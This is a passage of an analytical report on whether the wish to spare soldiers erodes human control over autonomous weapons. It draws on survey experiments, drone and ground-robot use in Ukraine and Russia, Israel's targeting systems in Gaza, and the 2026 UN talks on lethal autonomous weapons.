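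The second was a drone that dropped bombs and had hit its intended target in 98 percent of cases. Twenty-eight percent paid for a person to assist its decisions, while 40 percent bought video recordings of the bombings and 39 percent an emergency communication system. Many who wanted a person involved said that bombs could kill innocent people. Others thought recordings would show whether the drone had hit the right target, or help improve the drone.

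The exercise suggests that many voters see human control as one safeguard among several. A government might persuade them to accept less of it in return for accurate software and a record of each attack. But people who leave out one feature to get another are not necessarily happy to go without it, and the 98 percent figure may have reassured them. The exercise does not show whether voters would also accept less human control to save soldiers.

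### Who gets the blame?

Leaders may care less about whether voters like a weapon than about whom voters will blame when it kills the wrong people. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans for *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than for those caused by a remotely controlled one, and 55 percent said the same about moral responsibility.

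Yet people who expected accountability to be harder were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. In the main experiment, telling participants that officers would answer for any unlawful deaths also made no significant difference. Hardly anyone mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice.

An autonomous weapon could reduce the risk that a leader will have to explain soldiers' deaths and also make it harder to blame anyone for civilian deaths. Voters might not object in advance to either effect. A leader who fears blame would therefore have a worrying motive to give up human control, unrelated to jamming or speed.

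Without an operator, blame could still fall on the commander who launched the weapon or the officials who approved it. In the United States, the senior review would make those officials easy to identify after a disaster, so a cautious official might prefer to keep an operator in the loop, partly to have someone else to blame. The survey's respondents judged how hard it would be to assign responsibility in an imaginary case, and people may judge quite differently after seeing pictures of a real one.

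### The missing experiment

To test the casualty-aversion argument properly, an experiment would have to vary both how many of a country's own soldiers are likely to die and how much control people keep over the weapon. None of these experiments does that:

| Experiment or survey | Varies deaths among own troops? | Varies human control? |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh and Schulzke | Yes, through the type of attack | No |
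| Horowitz (2016) | Yes, by saying that the weapons protect troops | No |
| *Algorithmic Aversion?* | No, they are safe either way | Yes, as a choice between two drones |
| Jungherr and colleagues | No | Yes, across six uses of AI |
| Allison and colleagues | No | No |

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* is a registered American experiment that was planned for May 2026 with about 1,500 adults. It was to compare different ways of governing autonomous weapons and AI judges and to vary human control, but its registered summary does not mention soldiers' deaths.

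A conjoint experiment, the method Allison and colleagues used, could measure how voters weigh soldiers' lives against human control. People judge imaginary operations whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature changes support. Suppose support for an attack fell by one percentage point for every soldier expected to die, and by 20 points when no person approved the targets. Voters would then give up human approval if doing so saved more than 20 soldiers.

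The story would need to explain why human control would get more soldiers killed. For example, the drone's operators might have to work within range of enemy artillery, or jamming might leave a platoon without support unless the drone could attack on its own. The story would also have to state how accurate the weapon was. Otherwise participants would guess, and what looked like a dislike of autonomy might be a fear of hitting civilians.

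The most informative result would be whether the dislike of autonomy shrinks as more soldiers' lives are at stake. In a simple version, one story would put no soldiers at risk and another would put 50 at risk, and each would come with either a remote or an autonomous weapon. That makes four groups. The researchers would measure how much less popular the autonomous weapon was in each story, and then compare the two differences. With 1,000 participants split equally and support near 50 percent, the margin of error on that comparison would be

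1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 ÷ 250) ≈ 12 percentage points

Most of the samples in the table could therefore miss an effect of eight or ten points. Halving the margin of error would require a sample of 4,000 people.

If voters' dislike of autonomy stayed the same however many soldiers were at risk, public casualty aversion would be a poor explanation for the loss of human control. Leaders might still act on the belief that this dislike weakens when more soldiers are at risk, just as they seem to have acted on an overestimate of how strongly voters would react to casualties. The experiment would therefore also need to ask officials and officers what they would choose and what they think voters would accept.

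## What do the wars in Ukraine and Gaza show?

The war in Ukraine is close to a natural test of the casualty-aversion argument. The Ukrainian and Russian armies fight over the same ground and jam each other's drones, but Russia has accepted far heavier losses. If the fear of losing soldiers drives autonomy, Ukraine should have gone much further than Russia in adopting it. Gaza allows a different comparison. Soldiers' deaths carry great political weight in Israel, but Hamas could do little to jam Israeli aircraft, so jamming, the strongest pressure for autonomy in Ukraine, was largely absent.

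Almost all the evidence comes from officials, arms makers or anonymous soldiers, who have their own reasons for what they say, so it matters who made each claim.

### An army short of people

Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that Ukrainian front-line units are often at 50 to 60 percent of their intended strength, and some are at only 30 percent. In some sectors, at most 12 soldiers hold five to ten kilometres of front. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation.

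A shortage of soldiers and a reluctance to lose them are different motives for using autonomous weapons, but in Ukraine they are hard to separate. Deaths are one cause of the shortage, and fear of death is presumably one reason men avoid the draft. In 2024 the government lowered the conscription age from 27 to 25, but it chose to accept a larger shortage rather than give in to American pressure to call up 18-year-olds. Some of the shortage therefore comes from casualty aversion, which in this case works through recruitment instead of elections.

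### What the ground robots do

Ukraine has responded partly with ground robots, small uncrewed vehicles that soldiers usually steer from a distance. They carried out 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to official figures in Farrell (2026), *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Russian pilots now watch the area behind the front through the cameras of small first-person-view (FPV) drones, and they attack so much of what moves there that ordinary vehicles can hardly deliver supplies or collect the wounded.

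The defence ministry said ground robots make it possible "to minimize the risk to humans on the front". *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, published by UNITED24 Media, the news outlet of Ukraine's official fundraising platform, also gives saving lives as the robots' main purpose. Units have an incentive to overreport missions, because they earn points for each successful one they log and can spend the points on equipment. But this is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise in the count over nine months, and the government had also bought many more robots.

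Few of these missions involve attacking anyone. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. Supplies used to move from trucks to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Robots now cover much of the last stretch. The brigade's monthly robot deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later, and the brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead.

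One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The army lost six robots trying to reach him through Russian fire and difficult terrain. The seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a robot about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a casualty. The trip took 12 hours, and the robot survived a drone hit. Russian forces also target such missions, and *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) describes the resulting losses. Rescue teams sent along these routes would probably have lost people on several of the attempts.

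The wish to spare soldiers explains these machines well. But Bidochko concludes that the fleet mainly takes over labour and adds little killing power. The fleet is therefore weak evidence about human control over the use of force, since a robot that carries water does not select targets, even if it drives itself.

Armed robots are better evidence. In August 2024, Ukrainian commandos crossed the Black Sea to raid the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat instead landed a robot there with a machine gun and software that helped aim it. The brigade responsible says the robot engaged targets on shore. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes another operation without infantry, and UNITED24 Media reports dozens of robot assaults.

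The largest robot assault on record is known only from Russian claims. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* recounts claims by Russian Telegram channels in November 2026 that 28 armed Ukrainian robots had attacked near the town of Lyman. Eighteen supposedly carried two anti-tank launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight were meant to blow themselves up. The channels said Russian troops had repelled the attack.

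UNITED24 Media describes an armed ground robot as a "remotely operated assault unit". Soldiers control it from off the battlefield and still decide when to shoot. Assaulting a defended position is about the most dangerous job in an army, so if sparing soldiers led straight to autonomy, we would expect to find it in assault robots.

### Where software has taken over

Autonomy in attacks has advanced further in flying drones, which never carried pilots. These drones do most of the killing. Fedorov, by then out of office, said in September 2026 that they accounted for 95 percent of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). He also called for an "Army of Robots".

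Terminal guidance, which lets a drone finish its attack after losing its radio link, reached Ukraine's FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and its medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, Trench Art reports. In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, this kind of guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. The Decoder gives the underlying figures as 10 to 20 percent without it and 70 to 80 percent with it. The average number of drones needed for one hit is

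drones per hit = 1 ÷ success rate

Based on CSIS estimates, hitting a target takes between five and ten drones without the software and fewer than two with it. The estimates come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, who have reason to exaggerate, but the saving would be large even if they did. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. An army that cared nothing for its soldiers' lives would still buy it, because it saves several drones per target and the time pilots would spend flying them.

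The pilot still chooses the target, but the software can now take over earlier. CSIS reports that the range at which the software recognises targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. If jamming cuts the link when the software takes over, the time in which nobody can call off the attack has more than tripled. At two kilometres, the range in the best conditions, it would be 72 seconds.

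Long-range drones leave more to the software. According to the defence ministry's account in *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026), they navigate by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. For the final approach, they switch from manual guidance to autonomous control, and the software looks for military equipment in the video. Unless someone has marked a particular vehicle beforehand, a person has chosen only the place and the type of target.

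Drones that intercept other drones may leave little for a person to do. In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, Fedorov describes an interceptor whose operator selects the target with one click. Software then flies the drone there and guides it in. The newest Russian attack drones reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, crossing a kilometre in six or seven seconds, which is a good reason to automate interception. A mistake also usually does less harm than in a ground attack, because the target has nobody aboard.

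Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a report in New Scientist. The same report describes a possible exception. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that about two years earlier his side had sent ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. The account of this one-off test comes from a man who wants the rules relaxed and is building an autonomous air defence system with 64 drones. If it is accurate, people chose when and where to send the drones, which then found and attacked their targets without further human control.

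The ministry is looking for more capable software. OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, says that the ministry tested drones that can detect and strike moving ground targets by themselves, and that six of the seven companies passed. Drones with this ability may still need approval before they strike.

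Pilots still flew most of Ukraine's drones in June 2026, and the country's principle was to keep a human in the loop for combat decisions. But Danylo Tsvok, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters he expected that AI might eventually become faster than people, whose involvement would then slow decisions down (*Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, AsiaOne, 2026). He was talking about speed and data. The report mentions the shortage of soldiers only as a reason for ground robots.

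Another response to jamming, drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, has spread just as quickly. Their share of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses has risen from about a fifth to 70 percent, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but its choice shows that even an army short of people can expand remote control under heavy jamming.

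### What Russia has automated

Britain's Ministry of Defence estimated that about a million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded by June 2025. Fedorov said in February 2026 that Russia was losing 156 soldiers for every square kilometre it took in the Donetsk region, and that Ukraine wanted to raise the figure above 200. Both estimates come from Russia's opponents, but few people seriously doubt that its losses have been very large.

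On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, an 18-year-old accounting student. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reposted Al Jazeera report, cites a New York Times analysis that calls this the first recorded Russian use of a fully autonomous attack drone. Ukrainian officials who examined the wreckage found no antenna. The drone carried a small commercial computer made by Nvidia, and the officials think its software was searching for a type of target, probably propane tanks.

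The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have watched its video or called it off. It is harder to tell from the wreckage what people decided beforehand. They may have sent the drone to search the whole city, or to find a propane tank at one petrol station whose location they already knew. In either case, the software seems to have made the final selection. If so, The Decoder's statement, based on CSIS, that no AI in use handled every step from identifying a target to striking it would be out of date.

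The attack saved no Russian soldiers, because the missiles and preprogrammed drones Russia had been using against Ukrainian cities for years had no one aboard either. The new drone's advantage was that jamming its radio could not stop it.

There have been other cases besides Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Analysts also think Russia has been flying jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, partly to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

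These are the decisions that people reportedly still make:

| System | What a person decides | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian armed ground robot | Where it goes and when it shoots, with some help in aiming | Ukrainian officials and soldiers |
| Ukrainian FPV drone with terminal guidance | Which target to attack | Soldiers and makers interviewed by CSIS |
| Ukrainian interceptor | Which incoming drone to attack, in one click | Ukrainian minister |
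| Ukrainian quadcopters in the Bakhmut test | When and where to send them | Drone maker |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia | The type of target, and presumably the area | Journalists, citing Ukrainian officials |

The Ukrainian and Russian armies also use software, called Delta and Svod respectively, that collects reports from drones and other sensors, maps enemy positions and suggests what to attack. Both sides say a commander chooses among the options. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that outsiders cannot find out how far this is true, and that commanders under pressure "often do as AI suggests".

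### Does the same outcome need the same cause?

Russia is far more willing than Ukraine to lose soldiers, yet it has developed similar weapons. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that both countries have used drones whose software recognises targets and guides the drone to them, and that both are moving quickly toward full autonomy. Casualty aversion therefore does not seem necessary for this move toward autonomy. Jamming is the obvious common cause, since it stops both countries' drones equally easily.

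The comparison would be weaker evidence if Russia had automated its drones to keep up with Ukraine, because Ukraine's need to save scarce soldiers would then have led indirectly to Russia's automation too. The dates make this less likely. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia began work on autonomous guidance in 2023, two years before terminal guidance spread through Ukraine's FPV fleet. But both armies collect each other's wreckage, so neither has developed its drones independently.

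Russia, too, is somewhat averse to losses. It called up 300,000 men in autumn 2022, and hundreds of thousands of others left the country. The government then relied on large bonuses to attract volunteers. The two armies differ in how much they fear losses, but neither is an example of an army that does not fear them at all.

Russia seems to have gone further than Ukraine in letting drones select targets in actual attacks, although its government is more willing to lose soldiers. This fits poorly with the casualty-aversion argument. A better explanation may be that Russia worries less about killing civilians. Ukraine fights partly on its own territory and depends on foreign governments that ask about the laws of war, so it has more to lose if a drone mistakes a bus for an army truck.

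Casualty aversion might still determine which tasks an army automates first. Ukraine sent robots to carry supplies and fetch the wounded where soldiers were dying in large numbers, and Russia has done this too. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026). The Ukrainian General Staff's separate count is only 3,213 since 2022, so the official figures conflict, but either implies a large fleet.

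Ukraine also says these losses force Russia to put troops and armoured vehicles back on supply runs. If so, Russia prefers to send robots and sends people when it has none. Ukraine has fewer people to send. The two armies may differ less in which jobs they give to machines than in what they do when the machines run out. It is hard to be more precise without a comparable count of Russian missions.

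In Ukraine's forces, at least, the wish to spare soldiers best explains the use of ground robots, which people mostly steer, while jamming and speed best explain the autonomous software in flying drones. People still steer most ground robots partly because mud, craters and rubble make it harder for software to drive across a battlefield than to fly over it. Ground robots may therefore gain autonomy later, for the same reasons that flying drones did.

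### Whose deaths matter in Israel?

Israel conscripts most young Jewish men and women, so many voters have a child, sibling or friend in uniform. In *Israel's Death Hierarchy* (2012), Yagil Levy, a political sociologist at the Open University of Israel, traces the country's growing sensitivity to military deaths largely to the 1982 invasion of Lebanon, which many Israelis regarded as a war of choice. Secular middle-class families had supplied much of the combat force, and they had the confidence and connections to protest.

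In February 1997, two Israeli helicopters taking troops to Lebanon collided, killing 73 soldiers. Four mothers of soldiers then founded a movement calling for Israel to leave southern Lebanon, which it did in 2000. Their campaign was not the only reason, but it showed how families' grief, or their fear of loss, could become political pressure.

The hierarchy in Levy's title ranks lives by how willing a state is to risk them. If the deaths of middle-class soldiers become too politically damaging, the army can rely more on soldiers from poorer or more religious communities, which are less likely to protest. It can also use more firepower, which protects its soldiers but endangers civilians on the other side. Levy developed the comparison with the United States and Britain in *Whose Life Is Worth More?* (2019). His account is close to the theory of risk-transfer war, but it adds that a state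 does not value all its own soldiers' lives equally.

In the Gaza war of 2008–09, Israel lost ten soldiers, four of them to friendly fire, while about 1,400 Palestinians died. Levy's account would predict such a gap, though the difference in weapons between the two sides would have produced a large gap anyway.

Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and fighters took 251 hostages. Israel then sent a large ground force into Gaza, where more than 400 of its soldiers died over the next two years. This fits the evidence that people accept more losses when they think the stakes are high. The army may still have been trying to avoid losses, and before this war Bennett had found that casualty aversion was a motive for Israel's uncrewed systems.

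### Machines that go in first

Before 7 October, Israel had already replaced some soldiers on the Gaza border with tower-mounted machine guns that operators fired from control rooms. The army had come to rely on the barrier and had few troops nearby. On the morning of the attack, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the guns and their communications equipment, The New York Times reported that month. The guns kept their operators away from the fence, but attackers could disable them without having to defeat any soldiers.

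During the ground war, the army sent remote-controlled bulldozers ahead of its troops to clear roads and knock down buildings that might contain bombs. Israel Aerospace Industries, the state-owned company that developed one version, presented it as a way to keep the driver out of danger. Journalists also reported that the army had packed old armoured personnel carriers with explosives, steered them into built-up areas by remote control and blown them up.

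These vehicles clearly serve force protection, and they do not require autonomy. A person decides where the carrier goes and when it explodes. The danger to anyone still in the neighbouring houses depends on the size of the explosion and on what that person knows about who is there. Risk can therefore shift from soldiers to civilians even when a human fully controls each attack.

In 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported, citing soldiers, that Israeli army units had forced Palestinians to enter tunnels and buildings ahead of the troops to check for explosives. The army said its orders prohibit this. If the soldiers' accounts are accurate, some units tried to avoid losses by using prisoners for the same job that other units gave to robots.

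### Machines that supply targets

Israel's best-known military AI systems in Gaza are the Gospel, a decision-support system that recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which, according to journalists, rates how likely individual people are to be militants. Neither fires a weapon. Officers approve the targets, and pilots or drone operators carry out the strikes.

The public account of Lavender comes mainly from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army had checked a sample and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. At that error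 rate, the full list would have included about 3,700 people by mistake.

The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence from different sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reported review times. The dispute is partly about what to call Lavender, since a database that ranks people could influence an analyst as much as a list of targets would. But the two accounts of how analysts check targets also contradict each other, and outsiders cannot inspect the records needed to determine which is accurate.

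The longer a target list is, the harder it is to check each name carefully. Using the reported figures, reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so twenty people working eight hours a day could finish in less than two days. At four minutes per name, they would need about 15 days. At an hour per name, which is not excessive for deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group, they would need about 231 days. An army that wants to attack everyone on the list within weeks must hire many more reviewers or accept a superficial check.

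The need to protect soldiers does not explain that hurry well. Abraham's sources said the army often attacked suspected militants at home with their families, because the suspects were easier to find there. The pilot faced much the same danger whether an analyst had spent 20 seconds or an hour checking the target. The software also did not take anyone off the battlefield, because it replaced the work of intelligence staff.

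The demand for targets explains more. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview before the war that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, a new system produced 100 a day, about 730 times the earlier rate. One of Abraham's sources described constant pressure from superiors to supply more targets.

Soldiers' safety may have mattered indirectly. Commanders who expected heavy losses in a ground invasion had a reason to kill as many Hamas fighters as possible from the air first, and Levy's account suggests that they would accept more civilian deaths to do so. Revenge, pressure to show results and the aim of destroying Hamas would also have increased the demand for targets. The reporting on Lavender offers little evidence that commanders linked the pace of approvals to the danger facing the infantry, which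 would be needed to show that casualty aversion shortened the reviews.

### The air campaign against Iran

The United States also seems to have used AI mainly to find more targets in its 2026 air campaign against Iran. Jungherr and colleagues cite press reports that AI-enabled target selection let US forces hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time, as well as reports of civilian casualties. These reports don't link the software to lower risk for American troops. Bombing from the air did keep soldiers off the ground, but NATO had done the same over Kosovo without such software. Pilots still had to fly and were still at risk, as the loss of the F-15E showed. Faster targeting might shorten the campaign and expose them on fewer days, or a longer list of targets might require more flights. The software most directly saved work for targeting staff, who were in much less danger than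 the crews.

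## Can commitments to human control withstand this pressure?

Governments have promised for years that people will keep control of weapons. Most of these promises are political, so a government can break them without breaking the law. Many also let each government decide how much control is enough. A government that wants to save soldiers, or to fire before its enemy does, may decide that very little control is enough.

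### What have states promised?

Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, which effectively gives each a veto. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, under which humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. But the interaction between people and machines "may take various forms", and no principle requires human control over each attack. By November 2024 the treaty's expert group had a provisional draft that described human control and judgment as essential, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

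More than 50 states have endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version, from February 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version that other states endorsed that November omits both. It calls for "appropriate care" from the people who develop and use military AI, within a responsible human chain of command.

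The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025. The vote was 152 to 4 with 11 abstentions in 2023, 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions in 2024, and 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions in 2025. The United States supported the first two resolutions and joined Russia in opposing the third.

The newest promise is also the least formal. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had affirmed in writing that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons,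 which is a narrower promise and much easier to interpret.

None of these promises is legally binding, but the existing laws of war are, and they already demand much human judgment. For example, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires constant care to spare civilians. Norway argued in 2026 that this can oblige people to reassess an attack as circumstances change, so a judgment made before launch is not always enough. But the United States, Israel and Turkey have never joined that protocol, and its parties disagree about what it requires of someone who launches an autonomous weapon.

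### What did the experts agree in September 2026?

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible "instrument", a word that leaves open whether it would be a treaty. The group had met formally for 30 days over three years. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the group's report a diplomatic breakthrough but its definition only a partial success.

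The definition covers a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said hours before the adoption that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, not what its designers built it for. He also distinguished between a group of targets that personnel have selected, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system chooses.

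A drone sent to look for howitzers in an orchard would therefore meet the definition, but a drone aimed at one howitzer the operator had marked apparently would not. The case of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive is as unclear here as it is under the American directive.

Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", as a missile and its launcher are. The adopted wording requires only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a military network, one sensor might spot a target, a computer elsewhere might check it, and any of several weapons might attack it. The combination could change from one attack to the next, so nobody could say in advance which machines made up the autonomous weapon. That would make it harder to say who was supposed to control it.

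The clause on human control also changed. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The adopted report refers to "control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly. Delegates argued at length about the new word order in the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel welcomed it because the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control while a weapon operates. Pakistan objected that if "human" describes only the judgment, a reader might conclude that a machine can exercise the control. Britain had earlier told Portugal, which raised a similar point, that controls exercised by people are only some of those an army may need, and that the critical thing is to keep human judgment in applying the law.

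The draft also lost safeguards in the last days. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours proposing changes behind closed doors. Each delegation had around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as the others, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The two countries got the group to remove requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, a reference to ethical considerations, and a requirement that people check targets selected by AI before an attack. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports the removal of the target-checking requirement.

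Another deletion matters for weapons that operate for a long time without contact. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep a rule that only a human could change a system's targets and mission parameters, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The following week, France listed limits on systems changing their own mission parameters among the elements missing from the adopted report, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

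The report still has some value for people who want limits. Russia and the United States have both accepted a definition of autonomous weapons and the principle that complying with the law requires human judgment. The chair also told the preparatory meeting that the report requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of such a weapon. Future negotiators could build on these points. But the report creates no legal duties, and Turkey said for the record that it would join the consensus only on that understanding.

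### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The next decision was up to the CCW's five-day review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that support produced very little. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. During the last night, the majority gave up the promise of a protocol and offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions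 and restrictions had been removed.

The result commits states to more talks, which may or may not lead to anything binding. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States, though according to the account, Russia made most of the final objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weakened outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including both countries.

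States that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s after talks there produced only weaker restrictions. Russia could not block such a treaty, but it would not have to join. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums for roughly this reason. A government that fears falling behind Russia would have to decide whether to accept limits that Russia had refused.

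### Protecting troops as an argument in Geneva

Politicians at home often speak of saving soldiers' lives, but in the UN talks this argument tends to appear as a point about time or self-defence.

In September, Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant control, and gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. Just before the report's adoption, Turkey expressed a related reservation, saying that the draft clause on mission parameters should not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within limits a human had approved beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation".

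Turkey's wording could cover more than Singapore's example. An air-defence gun that stops a missile is protecting itself and the people around it. An uncrewed vehicle that shoots at a soldier carrying an anti-tank weapon is arguably protecting itself too, even if nobody from its own side is nearby.

Some governments also argue that protecting their own forces helps civilians. The list Deptula quotes from earlier Geneva talks includes reducing the need to shoot immediately in self-defence. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons had large advantages and could significantly reduce harm. It also supported human control, but said states should decide the "specific forms and methods" for themselves.

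The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) answered the point about time by separating control over a weapon from control over its effects. In its view, the laws of war require people to anticipate, direct and limit what a weapon does in a particular attack, which does not always mean steering it or watching it constantly. A warship's crew can do that by choosing when to switch on an automatic gun and what it may fire at. Norway similarly replied to Singapore that when the law calls for a judgment, a person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point, but that nobody has to control the weapon the rest of the time.

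This reply works well for air defence, because the crew makes the important decisions before the missile appears. It is harder to apply to a drone that searches a valley for hours, because nobody can make a new judgment once the radio link fails. The law might then require the drone to stop by itself when it loses contact, which an army facing heavy jamming does not want.

### Would a ban on targeting people leave soldiers undefended?

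The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules that the experts' draft lacked. The first would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target profile otherwise represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

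The second rule excludes objects that are military targets only because of how they are being used at the time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. An attack planned while the soldiers were aboard might arrive after they had left, whereas a tank would still be a military vehicle.

Whether these rules would endanger soldiers depends on what the weapon is defending against:

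| Autonomous weapon | Ban on targeting people | Limit to military objectives by nature |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drone that searches an orchard for howitzers | Allowed, even though it may kill the crew | Allowed |
| Gun at a base that fires at a civilian car believed to carry a bomb | Allowed | Banned |
| Gun that fires at a commercial drone spotting for artillery | Allowed | Unclear |
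| Gun that fires at infantry attacking a trench | Banned | Banned |

The rules would still allow the best-established defensive weapons, such as the ship's gun. Such a gun may well count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the UN definition, because it can kill the crew of an aircraft even though its designers built it to stop missiles. But the ICRC would still permit it because its target profile is a missile.

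Commercial drones pose a difficulty for the rule. Soldiers in Ukraine face thousands of small drones, some of which began as consumer products. A drone carrying a grenade is presumably a weapon by nature, but an unarmed one that only watches may be a military objective by use. Nobody is aboard, so the risk of wrongly killing someone is much lower than with a bus, though debris can still hurt people below. The drafters could exempt attacks on aircraft with nobody aboard. Without that exemption, many armies would probably refuse the rule.

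The ICRC's rule would do the most good, and meet the most resistance, where troops fear car bombs. The vehicles in Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021 looked like threats to American troops, but both were full of civilians or surrounded by them. The rule would have barred autonomous weapons from attacking either. It would not have prevented those two strikes, because people chose the targets, but it would keep software from making the same mistake faster and more often. However, it would also require a person at every gate where a car bomb might appear.

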